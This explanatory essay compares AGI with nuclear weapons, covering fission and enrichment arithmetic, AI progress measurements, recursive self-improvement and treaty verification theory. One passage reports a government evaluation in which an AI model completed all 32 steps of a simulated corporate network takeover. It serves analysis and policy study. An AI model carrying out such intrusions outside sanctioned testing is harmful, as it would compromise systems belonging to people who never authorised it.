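# How AGI differs from nuclear weapons as a strategic object

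## What is being compared, and why strategists compare it

A nuclear weapon is an explosive device that draws its energy from splitting or fusing atomic nuclei. The United States built the first ones in 1945, and nine states now have them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at most cognitive work, though definitions vary and experts dispute whether any current system qualifies. Officials, company heads and scholars often reason about AGI as if it were a new atomic bomb, and so borrow policies from nuclear history, such as deterrence (preventing an act by convincing the actor that it would lose more than it gained), non-proliferation (keeping a dangerous capability from spreading to more holders), international inspection, or a state-run crash programme. Whether these policies suit AGI depends a good deal on how the two technologies work.

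### The bomb

A neutron that strikes a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239 can split it, releasing energy and two or three new neutrons, any of which may split another nucleus. How the reaction proceeds depends on *k*, the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1, runs steadily if it is exactly 1, as in a power reactor, and grows exponentially if it is above 1. With *k* = 2, splitting a kilogram of uranium takes about 80 generations. Each generation lasts around a hundred-millionth of a second, so the whole process takes less than a microsecond and releases roughly as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb.

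Fissile material is uranium or plutonium that can sustain this explosive reaction, and it is hard to obtain. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Enrichment raises that share to a few per cent for most power reactors and about 90 per cent for weapons. Plutonium barely occurs in nature, so reactors make it from the common isotope uranium-238, and a chemical plant then separates it from the spent fuel. A small lump of fissile material loses so many neutrons through its surface that *k* never reaches 1. The critical mass, the smallest amount that will sustain a reaction, is about 50 kilograms for a bare sphere of uranium-235 and about 10 for plutonium-239. Designers can use less by compressing the material or surrounding it with a reflector that sends neutrons back in.

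The warhead is the machine that takes the material past the critical point at the right instant. The Hiroshima bomb used a gun barrel to fire one piece of uranium into another, and the Nagasaki bomb used explosive charges to squeeze a plutonium core. Thermonuclear warheads use a fission explosion to ignite fusion in hydrogen isotopes. A delivery system, such as an aircraft or a missile, has to carry the warhead to its target. Material, warhead and delivery are separate industrial problems, and a state that has solved one may still be years from a usable arsenal.

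### The model

A frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models at a given date, is a very large mathematical function. It takes in a sequence of tokens (fragments of words or pieces of an image) and computes what should come next. The model weights are the numbers, stored in files, that determine what the function computes. A program sets them through training, starting from random values. It gives the model a stretch of text, measures how far the model's prediction was from the real continuation, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Later rounds of training reward the model for answers that people prefer, or for success at tasks whose results can be checked, such as writing code that passes its tests.

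Training uses compute, the computing power that specialised chips supply. Inference, which is running the trained model to do work, uses much less each time. A common rule of thumb puts training at about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, and inference at about two. By that rule, training a hypothetical model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, while a reply of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁴, or one thirty-billionth as much. Serving millions of users still requires large data centres. Training produces a set of files, which a computer can copy. Some developers keep these files on their own servers and sell access, while others publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and run.

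No agreed test marks the point at which such a model becomes AGI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) uses the term to mean human-level cognitive abilities and reserves "superintelligence" for anything beyond them. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI" and pictures a country's worth of geniuses in a data centre, defining it by what many copies could do together. Because the term is used so loosely, someone who likens AI to the bomb may mean a model on sale today, AGI, or a superintelligence that nobody has built, and a claim that is plausible for one of these can be plainly false for another.

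### Who draws the comparison, and why

Analysts have compared AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution, contact with extraterrestrials and dozens of other things. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) judges that the nuclear comparison has become the dominant one and now pervades government rhetoric, policy debate and the press. The best-known people who make the comparison use it for rather different purposes.

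Elon Musk compares AI with nuclear weapons to convey how dangerous it is, and has called it a "significantly higher risk", according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). Sam Altman of OpenAI uses the comparison to argue for a regulator. According to AI Frontiers, in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, he and colleagues want an international agency on the scale of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. John Ratcliffe, director of the CIA, said on 30 June 2026 that one could fairly call the capabilities of frontier models "akin to digital nuclear weapons". The Straits Times, in *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons*, took this as a tacit defence of Washington's new controls on releasing such models. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, uses the comparison to prepare readers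 for stricter rules later, when the strongest systems may come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials".

An essay in *Foreign Affairs*, which the Azerbaijani news site Minval published in Russian translation, presents that last phrase as Amodei's description of the most powerful models. In his own text, it describes a time that may come, perhaps soon. For now, he thinks cars, aircraft and medicines are a better comparison, and he wants a regulator modelled on the US aviation authority. Elsewhere in that text, though, he does liken AI to nuclear weapons in the present tense, when arguing that it will reset geopolitics and that democracies should form a coalition and deny advanced chips to their adversaries. Denying those chips would slow down Chinese developers that compete with Anthropic, though this doesn't refute his argument.

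These four men compare AI with different nuclear objects. Ratcliffe compares it with weapons, and Amodei, in his most quoted line, with nuclear material. Altman's proposed agency would resemble one that monitors nuclear material and facilities. The Bulletin reports that he has also suggested a counterpart to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees the safety of power plants. Comparing AI with a reactor supports licensing and safety engineering, but not deterrence.

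Strategists draw the comparison partly because the stakes are so large and partly because nuclear history offers a crash programme that succeeded, a few years of American monopoly and several decades of deterrence theory to study. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes experts and officials turning to all of these for guidance on superintelligence. The outcome also looks encouraging. John F. Kennedy predicted in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have the bomb within a decade, but only nine have it today, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This record explains why people who fear AI look to nuclear history first, although the essay published by Minval disputes how much of it the treaties and agencies achieved.

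### What scholars have made of it

Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 scholarly works in this literature. To find them, Hatz searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language works that paired AI with nuclear terms such as "arms control", "IAEA" or "Atoms for Peace", then checked their reference lists for more. Hatz included works that drew explicitly on the nuclear domain and mainly aimed to improve understanding of AI risk or governance. Hatz excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or argued for extending existing law to AI-enabled weapons.

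Comparisons between AGI and nuclear weapons fall into four problem areas. One group covers the early years of a transformative technology, from the discovery of fission in 1938 through the first attempts at international control, including whether secrecy among scientists gained any time. A larger group covers international security: arms races, the balance of power, and proposals such as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals threaten to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. A third covers institutions and agreements, with the IAEA and the arms-control treaties as models, usually with heavy reservations. The newest group covers domestic safety regulation and draws on nuclear power for lessons about licensing, liability and accident reporting.

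According to Hatz, the reviewed authors consistently concede that AI is intangible software while nuclear technology is physical, that AI advances at unprecedented speed, and that private firms dominate its development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear work. They also concede that outsiders find AI very hard to monitor and that there is no shared view of its dangers comparable to the one that followed Hiroshima. Critics add that AI is a general-purpose technology, useful across the whole economy, while a nuclear weapon is a narrow military device. Some of the historians among the 43 also doubt the method, because there was only one nuclear age and nobody can rerun it to see which decisions mattered.

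Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without a close likeness, and the review gives three ways. First, nuclear theory provides a vocabulary. Stafford and colleagues, for instance, combined the security dilemma of an arms race with the economics of a patent race, and found that spending on safety can increase risk if it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. Second, nuclear history provides warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy as an attempt to lock in an American lead, and a similar plan for AI may be rejected for the same reason. Third, the old nuclear proposals make bold proposals for AI respectable, since serious people once discussed handing all dangerous nuclear activity to an international body.

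This seems right but limited. The selection somewhat favors it, because a critic who simply thought the comparison misleading, and so neither worked through a nuclear case nor recommended anything, would not have been included in the 43. More importantly, none of the three uses is a reason to adopt a nuclear policy. Hatz acknowledges that transferring a policy directly requires close similarity. But "close similarity" is too vague to apply, because any two technologies are alike in some respects, and one can add similarities or differences to the list more or less at will.

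### From property to prescription

People who recommend applying a nuclear weapons policy to AI believe the policy worked for nuclear weapons. If it did, it worked because nuclear weapons have some particular property, so we can ask what that property is and whether AI shares it. This is easier to answer than the broader question of how the two differ, because we can ignore differences that don't bear on that property. If AI lacks the property, the policy may still be a good one because of some other feature of AI, but its advocates can no longer cite nuclear weapons as evidence. The policy may also have worked less well for nuclear weapons than people remember, which would weaken the case for applying it to AI.

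Export controls on an input hold a rival back only if the rival needs the input, cannot buy it elsewhere and cannot soon make it at home. The destructive power of the finished product gives a government a reason to impose the controls but does not make them work. For nuclear weapons, the input is fissile material and the equipment that produces it.

For AI, the usual candidate is the advanced chip. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that chips can be controlled in a way that data and algorithms cannot, because chips are physical objects and few firms can supply them. They also say the parallel with uranium weakens because chips emit no detectable radiation and because releasing trained weights spreads capability in a way that has no direct nuclear equivalent. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) similarly contrasts fission, which needs rare materials and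 complex plant, with models that spread cheaply once their weights are released. The test therefore leaves open how long advanced chips will stay scarce and how much a rival can do with weights that somebody else has trained.

The answer also depends on what the government is controlling. The Straits Times reported that on 12 June 2026 the United States placed an export control on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which forced the company to cut off access to them. The scarce resource in that case was a set of files held by one company. The effectiveness of such a ban depends on how well the company can guard the files and whether a competitor has something as good. The scarcity of chips affects it only indirectly.

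The table lists the properties that the main nuclear prescriptions depend on. Its middle column gives strategists' assumptions about the bomb, which were sometimes simpler than the facts. "Nuclear safeguards" are the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts material to weapons.

| Property | What strategists assumed about the bomb | Prescriptions that lean on it |
|---|---|---|
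| How capability grows | A state either has a working bomb or does not | A race to be first; a red line just short of the threshold |
| Civilian and military value | Outsiders can tell peaceful from military use | Sharing civilian technology in return for a promise not to build weapons |
| Manner of use | Weapons do their work by staying unused | Deterrence; limits on the size of arsenals |
| Who builds it | Governments build, own and command it | A state crash programme; treaties between governments |
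| How it is copied | Each new weapon needs its own fissile material, even if the design leaks | Non-proliferation; secrecy |
| What material it needs | Fissile material is scarce, physical and countable | Export control; nuclear safeguards |
| What tests reveal | An explosion shows outsiders that a weapon works | Test bans; deterrence by demonstrated capability |
| Whether its use can be traced | The victim will know whom to strike back at | Deterrence by threat of retaliation |

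## Whether capability arrives at a threshold or by degrees

Racing to be first makes sense if a capability arrives at a clear threshold, and so does setting a red line just short of it. Nuclear weapons seemed to have such a threshold, since a state either had a working bomb or did not. Physics supports this view of the first bomb, but less so of the arsenals that followed.

### Critical mass and what came after

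A nuclear explosion requires a critical mass, however skilled the designers are. The Hiroshima bomb held about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium. A state with a quarter of that amount and the same design could not have built even a weaker bomb.

Past that point, the gain in explosive power was enormous. The Hiroshima bomb released as much energy as about 15,000 tons of TNT, while a B-29, the heaviest American bomber of the war, could carry about 9 tons of conventional bombs. By weight of explosive, one aircraft matched about 1,700. This overstates the difference in damage, because much of the energy from a single huge explosion hits ground it has already flattened. The US Strategic Bombing Survey estimated after the war that 220 B-29s with ordinary bombs could have done the same damage to Hiroshima. The atomic bomb let a single aircraft destroy a city, which air forces could already do in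 one night with hundreds of aircraft. In March 1945, about 280 B-29s burned down much of Tokyo, killing perhaps 100,000 people.

Even the first threshold is partly a matter of degree. A bomb's yield depends on how far past critical the material gets before the heat blows it apart, and the Hiroshima bomb split less than 1 of its 64 kilograms of uranium. North Korea told China to expect about four kilotons from its first test, in 2006, and got less than one.

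Later advances in nuclear weapons changed the strategic position about as much as the first bomb did. The American fusion device of 1952 was roughly 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Long-range missiles, which the Soviet Union first tested in 1957, cut the warning of an attack from hours to about half an hour. Missile submarines, on patrol from 1960, gave the United States a more secure second-strike capability, meaning the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Countries that had the bomb also differed greatly in power. China tested one in 1964 but had no missile that could reach most of the United States until the early 1980s.

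### How much is enough

Once a state can absorb an attack and still destroy the attacker's cities, extra warheads add little to the threat. In the 1960s, the Pentagon under Robert McNamara calculated that 400 one-megaton warheads would kill 30 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy 76 per cent of Soviet industry. With 800, the figures rose only to 39 and 77 per cent.

Robert Jervis built a theory of strategy on this kind of satiation. In *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), he argued that when both sides have secure arsenals, neither can protect itself by building more, so numerical superiority gives no useful advantage. Matthew Kroenig disagrees. In his view, each side in a nuclear crisis accepts some risk of war to make the other back down, and the side that would suffer less can accept more risk. His 2013 study of 52 pairs of opponents in nuclear crises found that the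 side with more warheads won more often. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found that nuclear states were no more successful than others at using threats to make an opponent give something up. The cases are few, and the side with more warheads was often the United States, which had other advantages too, so I doubt that statistics alone can settle the disagreement.

The superpowers acted as though they needed more warheads. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 in 1967, partly because planners targeted Soviet weapons as well as cities, and the number of targets grew with the Soviet arsenal. Still, few people on either side of the dispute would value a state's ten-thousandth warhead as highly as its tenth.

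AI has no obvious equivalent of McNamara's 400 warheads. Once a model translates a contract correctly, a better model adds little to that task, but it can also do work that the earlier model failed at, including improving AI. Where two sides use AI against each other, as in attacking and defending software, the advantage goes to the side with the better model, so neither can say that it has enough while the other is still improving. A treaty that froze both sides at a comfortable level would therefore be harder to design for AI than for warheads.

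### The record of AI progress

Measured progress in AI has mostly been gradual. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the Californian nonprofit METR, tracks the length of tasks that models can complete. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks, runs the model six times on each task, and fits a curve of success rate against task length.

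GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 3.5 hours in the figures METR (2026) published in January. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours that spring. The doubling time was about seven months over the whole period from 2019, but about three months from 2024. Later estimates were around four months.

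These figures are rough. GPT-5 scored only 2 hours 17 minutes on an older set of tasks, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so the time horizon is not a sharp cutoff.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks into one score, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. Epoch AI, which compiles the index, finds that the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. It lists 13 models that set successive records from then until June 2026. The first two, OpenAI's o1-mini and o1, each beat the previous record by between six and seven points, or five to six months' progress at that pace. None of the other 11 gained more than 3.2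 points, which is less than three months' progress.

A new method can still change the rate of progress. Epoch AI dates a 90 per cent acceleration to April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Globaia, a dashboard that uses Epoch's data, has since put the frontier at 174, up from 162 in June 2026. If the scale has not changed, recent progress has been faster than the trend.

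### What a lead is worth

Suppose the leader's capability doubles every *d* months, and a follower reaches each level *L* months later. At time *t* the leader's capability is proportional to 2^(*t*/*d*) and the follower's to 2^((*t* − *L*)/*d*). Dividing one by the other gives:

ratio = 2^(*L*/*d*)

With steady exponential growth, a constant lag means a constant ratio between the leader and the follower. If the lag and the doubling time are both four months, the leader is always ahead by a factor of two.

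| Lag | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 4 months | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 12 months | 16 | 8 | 3.3 |
| 49 months | about 83,000 | about 4,900 | 128 |

The 49 months separate the first American nuclear test, in July 1945, from the first Soviet one, in August 1949. The ratio of American to Soviet bombs was undefined during those years because the Soviet Union had none. AI developers have had no such monopoly. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) summarises an essay of 30 November 2026 in which Amodei wrote that only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and that Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six to 12 months. With a four-month doubling time, a lead of six to 12 months would be a factor of 2.8 to 8. Open-weight models also trail the frontier by months rather than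 years.

Even a true nuclear monopoly gave the United States less leverage than one might expect. The country had about nine bombs in 1946 and about 170 in 1949, and its monopoly did not deter the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948.

The formula describes the length of software tasks, so it doesn't measure how much power a factor of two provides. On Epoch's index, the same four months amount to about five points, and the ratio between two scores is meaningless because the zero point is arbitrary. The formula also leaves out how many copies of a model each side can run and how quickly that side's companies and armed forces put them to use.

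It also assumes that both sides advance at the same pace. A follower can shorten the lag by learning from the leader's published methods, and a leader can lengthen it by using its models to speed up its own research. Even a small lead can be decisive if the leader has a crucial ability that the follower still lacks.

### Research that compounds

AI may have its own critical mass, and the best candidate is automated research. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". AI improving AI in this way is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI). Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes how it might work today. If a developer hands much of its coding and experimentation to its AI, the next model arrives sooner, does more of the work, and speeds up work on the one after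 that.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when such a process would sustain itself. Their model has two main quantities: *A*, the efficiency of AI algorithms, and *C*, the capability of the resulting models. Past discoveries affect how hard the next one is to make, usually by making it harder. Better algorithms also produce more capable models, which help to find further improvements. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. Progress accelerates by itself, with human labour and compute held fixed, if:

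(effect of *A* on new discoveries) + (effect of *A* on *C*) × (effect of *C* on new discoveries) > 1

If the total is below 1, growth slows unless developers add more people or chips. At exactly 1, growth is exponential, and above 1 the growth rate itself keeps rising. If, for example, the first effect is 0.4 and the second is 0.8, the third must exceed 0.75 for progress to sustain itself.

This is like *k* in a nuclear chain reaction, because in both cases the whole system's behaviour changes at 1. But weapon designers can calculate *k* in advance, whereas nobody knows the AI elasticities well. The elasticities may also fall as research runs short of human judgement, data or compute for experiments, so an acceleration could start and then die out.

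A chain reaction is also over almost at once, while each generation of models takes months, which leaves time to intervene. So Amodei compares his proposed remedy to a control rod in a reactor. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic now waits 14 days before a new frontier model can be used to help with research on its successors, and Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for AI progress to pass the critical point and become self-sustaining, each extra point on Epoch's index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They conclude that progress is not yet self-sustaining, because reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest a gain of about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. But they stress that the data are poor and that the figure has been rising.

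Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress, so that two years' worth of improvement takes one. In August 2026 the company reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of that report expressed less certainty about this, and that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

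METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times and AI's share of the acceleration as about 80 per cent. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met its threshold, but based this claim on the models it expected rather than those it had observed.

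So the August finding is no longer the company's position, but a doubled pace does not show that progress can sustain itself. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. But compute was still growing, and the economic model's test holds it fixed. The evidence is also hard to check, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. The benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to verify, which may exaggerate the gain. Employees who used the best internal model guessed that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but the company as a whole sped up only about twofold.

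The twofold line also differs from a critical mass in that nothing in particular happens when a model crosses it. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, Anthropic estimated an acceleration of 1.88, with a range of 1.62 to 2.28. The blogger thezvi points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that 32 of the company's 100 recalculations came to 2 or more, so the company could not be sure whether the model had crossed the line. Anthropic had earlier described a one-time jump in capability, but it now finds that a steeper slope fits better when newer models are included.

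### When small gains complete a chain

AI can cross a threshold in what it can accomplish even when the underlying capability improves gradually. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. On a fixed computing budget, GPT-4o averaged fewer than two steps and Claude Opus 4.6 about ten. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, on a larger budget, had become the first model to finish, completing all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22.

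An attacker who gets stuck at step 31 of 32 does not control the network, so the last few steps matter far more than the average number of steps completed would suggest. If a model succeeds at each step with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it completes all 32 with probability *p*³². It therefore finishes about 3 per cent of the time at 90 per cent reliability per step, 19 per cent at 95 per cent, and 72 per cent at 99 per cent. Real attackers can retry failed steps, so these figures are not realistic estimates, but they show how steady improvement can produce an abrupt change in results.

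This is good evidence that a lead of a few months can sometimes matter a lot. It is weaker evidence that a single threshold decides the competition. AISI's network had no active defenders, and an attack on a better-defended network would require more steps or greater reliability at each step. AI would then cross the thresholds for many different networks at different times, and a rival a few months behind would cross each one a few months later.

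### Harm that builds up slowly

The damage from AI may not arrive all at once either. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, argues that it resembles nuclear winter more than nuclear war. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight, and harvests fail far from any explosion. On this view, AI disrupts global systems in a similarly uncertain way, as disinformation, polarising algorithms and synthetic media erode trust. Treating AI as a sudden catastrophe could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race dangerous.

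The Modern War Institute also argues that AGI might bring benefits and power more gradually than nuclear weapons did. Everyone could see what had happened at Hiroshima, and Japan surrendered within days. Electricity and the internet took years or decades to spread, and countries gained from them according to how well they used them. Even a superintelligence might go unrecognised for a while, and its effects might depend on many other changes in industry and government.

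The comparison with nuclear winter is more accurate about how harm spreads than about how it begins, because a nuclear winter would follow a war that nobody could miss. Slow harm can also occur alongside fast harm. AI agents carried out several high-profile hacks in 2026, while the gradual effects that CISAC describes were still under way.

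## Civilian and military value in the same system

Rival states would worry less about gradual progress in AI if they could tell which improvements served armies and which served hospitals and banks. Strategists assumed that outsiders could make this distinction for nuclear technology, so that a state could run power stations and still convince others that it was not building a bomb. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) argues that "hard lines" separate peaceful from military nuclear use and make non-proliferation much easier, but that no similar lines separate harmless from harmful AI. The paper is right about AI, but the nuclear line is blurrier than it suggests, and inspection of nuclear plants succeeded largely for a different reason.

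### Detection and disclosure

Almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, so calling AI "dual use" explains little. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that two more specific properties determine how hard a technology is to control by treaty.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use of a technology. It depends on what the technology looks like, how its makers develop it, how armed forces deploy it and how quickly a civilian version can become a military one. Heavy guns and armour distinguish a battleship from a cargo ship, but many military drones look the same as civilian ones. Integration is how widely a country's economy and armed forces use the technology. Cheap technologies with many uses, such as drones, are highly integrated. Nuclear technology is not highly integrated because it is expensive and has few uses.

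Low distinguishability makes cheating hard to detect, so inspectors have to look closely. When integration is also high, close inspection is dangerous because inspectors also learn about things the treaty does not cover. If a treaty banned armed drones but allowed unarmed ones, for example, inspectors would have to enter civilian drone factories. There they could also learn how many military drones the country could build in wartime, which buildings to bomb, and how its best commercial products work.

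States can usually manage one of these problems. If weapons are easy to recognise, states can rely on satellites and spies. If a technology stands apart from everything else, they can let inspectors in. A technology with both problems falls into what Vaynman and Volpe call a dead zone for arms control. They examined 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time, giving 29 cases.

| | Low integration | High integration |
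|---|---|---|
| **High distinguishability** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. Few obstacles to a treaty | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. Treaties rely on national intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Low distinguishability** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Treaties may need intrusive inspections, which states can tolerate | 5 cases, including drones, cyber weapons and satellites since 1970. Almost no treaties |

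Rockets and satellites provide the best evidence, because they changed in opposite ways while the same two superpowers were negotiating. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, the military was putting its missiles in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from open pads. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed to limit missiles.

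Early military and civilian satellites were easy to tell apart, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections. Later spacecraft could dock with a satellite to repair or destroy it. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the Americans considered a civilian vehicle. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could expose sensitive information about other American space systems. Bad relations cannot fully explain why these talks failed when the 1967 treaty had succeeded, since the superpowers signed a missile agreement in June 1979 while their satellite talks were making no progress.

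Vaynman and Volpe class nuclear technology as low in distinguishability. They quote a 1963 American intelligence estimate that found the early stages of a plutonium weapons programme "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". Inspection was tolerable because a nuclear plant reveals little about a country's tanks, aircraft or other industries. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal secrets from their nuclear industry, but they raised no concern about anything beyond it. On this account, nuclear technology is easier to inspect than AI more because the nuclear industry is isolated than because its civilian and military uses are easy to tell apart.

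The theory has weaknesses. Only five cases fall in the dead zone, and Vaynman and Volpe themselves judged both the properties of each technology and the obstacles that negotiators faced. One of the five, biotechnology, does have a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, though the treaty lacks a working verification system. AI is not among the cases because the study leaves out technologies that merely improve weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors, and Vaynman and Volpe see AI as one of these. Their claim that AI belongs in the dead zone is therefore a prediction.

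### How much of the work is in reactor fuel

Klyman and Piliero overstate the case for a hard line between civilian and military uses when they say that enriching uranium to bomb grade and separating plutonium from spent fuel have no peaceful purpose. *The Devil's Work* notes that some naval vessels have compact reactors that run on very highly enriched uranium, which is a military use but not an explosive one. The physicist John Holdren writes in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* that separated plutonium can fuel power reactors as well as bombs. Many research reactors, including some that make medical isotopes, use uranium enriched to nearly 20 per cent, the threshold above which the IAEA classes it as highly enriched.

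The line also looks thinner if one measures it in work. An enrichment plant sorts uranium into a product with more uranium-235 and a waste stream, called tails, with less. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). The measure rests on an idea that Paul Dirac developed in 1941, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Separation Theory*. Dirac gave each kilogram of uranium a "value" that depends only on *x*, the fraction of it that is uranium-235:

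V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x* / (1 − *x*))

The value is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture becomes purer in either direction. The work of turning *F* kilograms of feed into *P* kilograms of product and *T* kilograms of tails is the value that the plant adds:

work = *P* × V(*x*ₚ) + *T* × V(*x*ₜ) − *F* × V(*x*f)

The amounts follow from the fact that the plant neither creates nor destroys atoms:

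*F* / *P* = (*x*ₚ − *x*ₜ) / (*x*f − *x*ₜ)

Making one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 per cent from natural uranium (0.711 per cent uranium-235), with tails of 0.3 per cent, requires 218 kilograms of natural uranium and 193 separative work units (SWU). Making one kilogram at 4 per cent, a typical level for reactor fuel, requires 5.28 SWU. One kilogram at 90 per cent requires 24.2 kilograms of that fuel, which takes about 128 SWU to make, so 66 per cent of the work has already been done once the uranium is reactor fuel.

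| Enrichment | SWU per kilogram | Kilograms needed for 1 kg at 90% | Share of the work already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 5.3 | 24.2 | 66% |
| 5% | 7.2 | 19.1 | 71% |
| 20% | 38 | 4.6 | 90% |
| 60% | 125 | 1.5 | 98% |
| 90% | 193 | 1 | 100% |

Most of the work of enriching uranium is removing uranium-238. By the time the uranium reaches 4 per cent uranium-235, the plant has discarded 194 of the 217 kilograms it will discard on the way to 90 per cent.

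Holdren does a similar calculation for uranium enriched to 93 per cent, which weapon designers are said to prefer. He estimates that the centrifuges that supply one large power reactor could instead enrich enough uranium for about 15 simple gun-type bombs a year, or about twice as many of the more efficient implosion type. His figures also imply that the same centrifuges could in theory make enough material for 20 gun-type bombs in about five months if they started with a year's supply of reactor fuel.

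Iran shows how hard it can be to infer a country's purpose from its enrichment plants. Before the American strikes of June 2025, it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which can be used in a bomb without further enrichment. Holdren calculates that its centrifuges could not have fuelled even its one power reactor, which runs on fuel supplied by Russia. But he thinks Iran wanted some combination of a weapons option, insurance in case Russia stopped supplying fuel, and a start on fuelling future reactors.

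Still, uranium enrichment can be measured. A treaty can limit the percentage of uranium-235, and an inspector can check a sample against that limit. The last third of the enrichment work also takes time, during which it may be discovered. A state can make matters clearer by not enriching at all, because it is much easier to establish that a country has no centrifuges than what its centrifuges are for. Klyman and Piliero point out that the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, under which its partners receive fuel and agree not to make their own.

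### The same skill repairs and attacks

AI has no equivalent of the percentage of uranium-235, which helps distinguish civilian from military uranium. A model checking the code of a program that opens image files might notice that a file with a false size in its header would make the program write past the memory set aside for it. To confirm the flaw, the model creates such a file and checks that the program crashes. A defender can then add a line that rejects false sizes, while an attacker can adjust the same file until the program runs the attacker's instructions instead of crashing.

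Attackers and defenders search for software flaws in the same way up to the point where the program crashes, and defenders often go further to find out how serious a flaw is. The repair can also help an attacker, who can compare the old and new versions of the program and then attack computers whose owners have not updated it. Whether the work is defensive depends on the owner's permission and what happens to the results, neither of which is a property of the AI model. A high score on a test of a model's ability to find flaws is therefore evidence that it could help with both attack and defense.

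Other fields have the same difficulty. Klyman and Piliero give the example of a system that helps chemists make new drugs but could also help a terrorist make neurotoxins. *The GPT Dilemma*, a 2024 OpenAI paper by Hickey, looks for a line between civilian and military use at each stage of a model's life. Computing power that a developer uses to model the climate can also support military planning. A model that helps doctors with diagnosis could sort battlefield casualties, and one that answers customers' questions could analyse intelligence. Hickey argues that the more general a model is, the easier it is to switch to military use, so the less its civilian use reveals about a state's intentions.

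Some military AI has few civilian customers, such as a narrow program that recognises tanks in radar images. But a general model can have military value even if nobody designed it for war. According to AI Frontiers, most military applications of AI will probably be things like decision support, which differ little from what companies buy.

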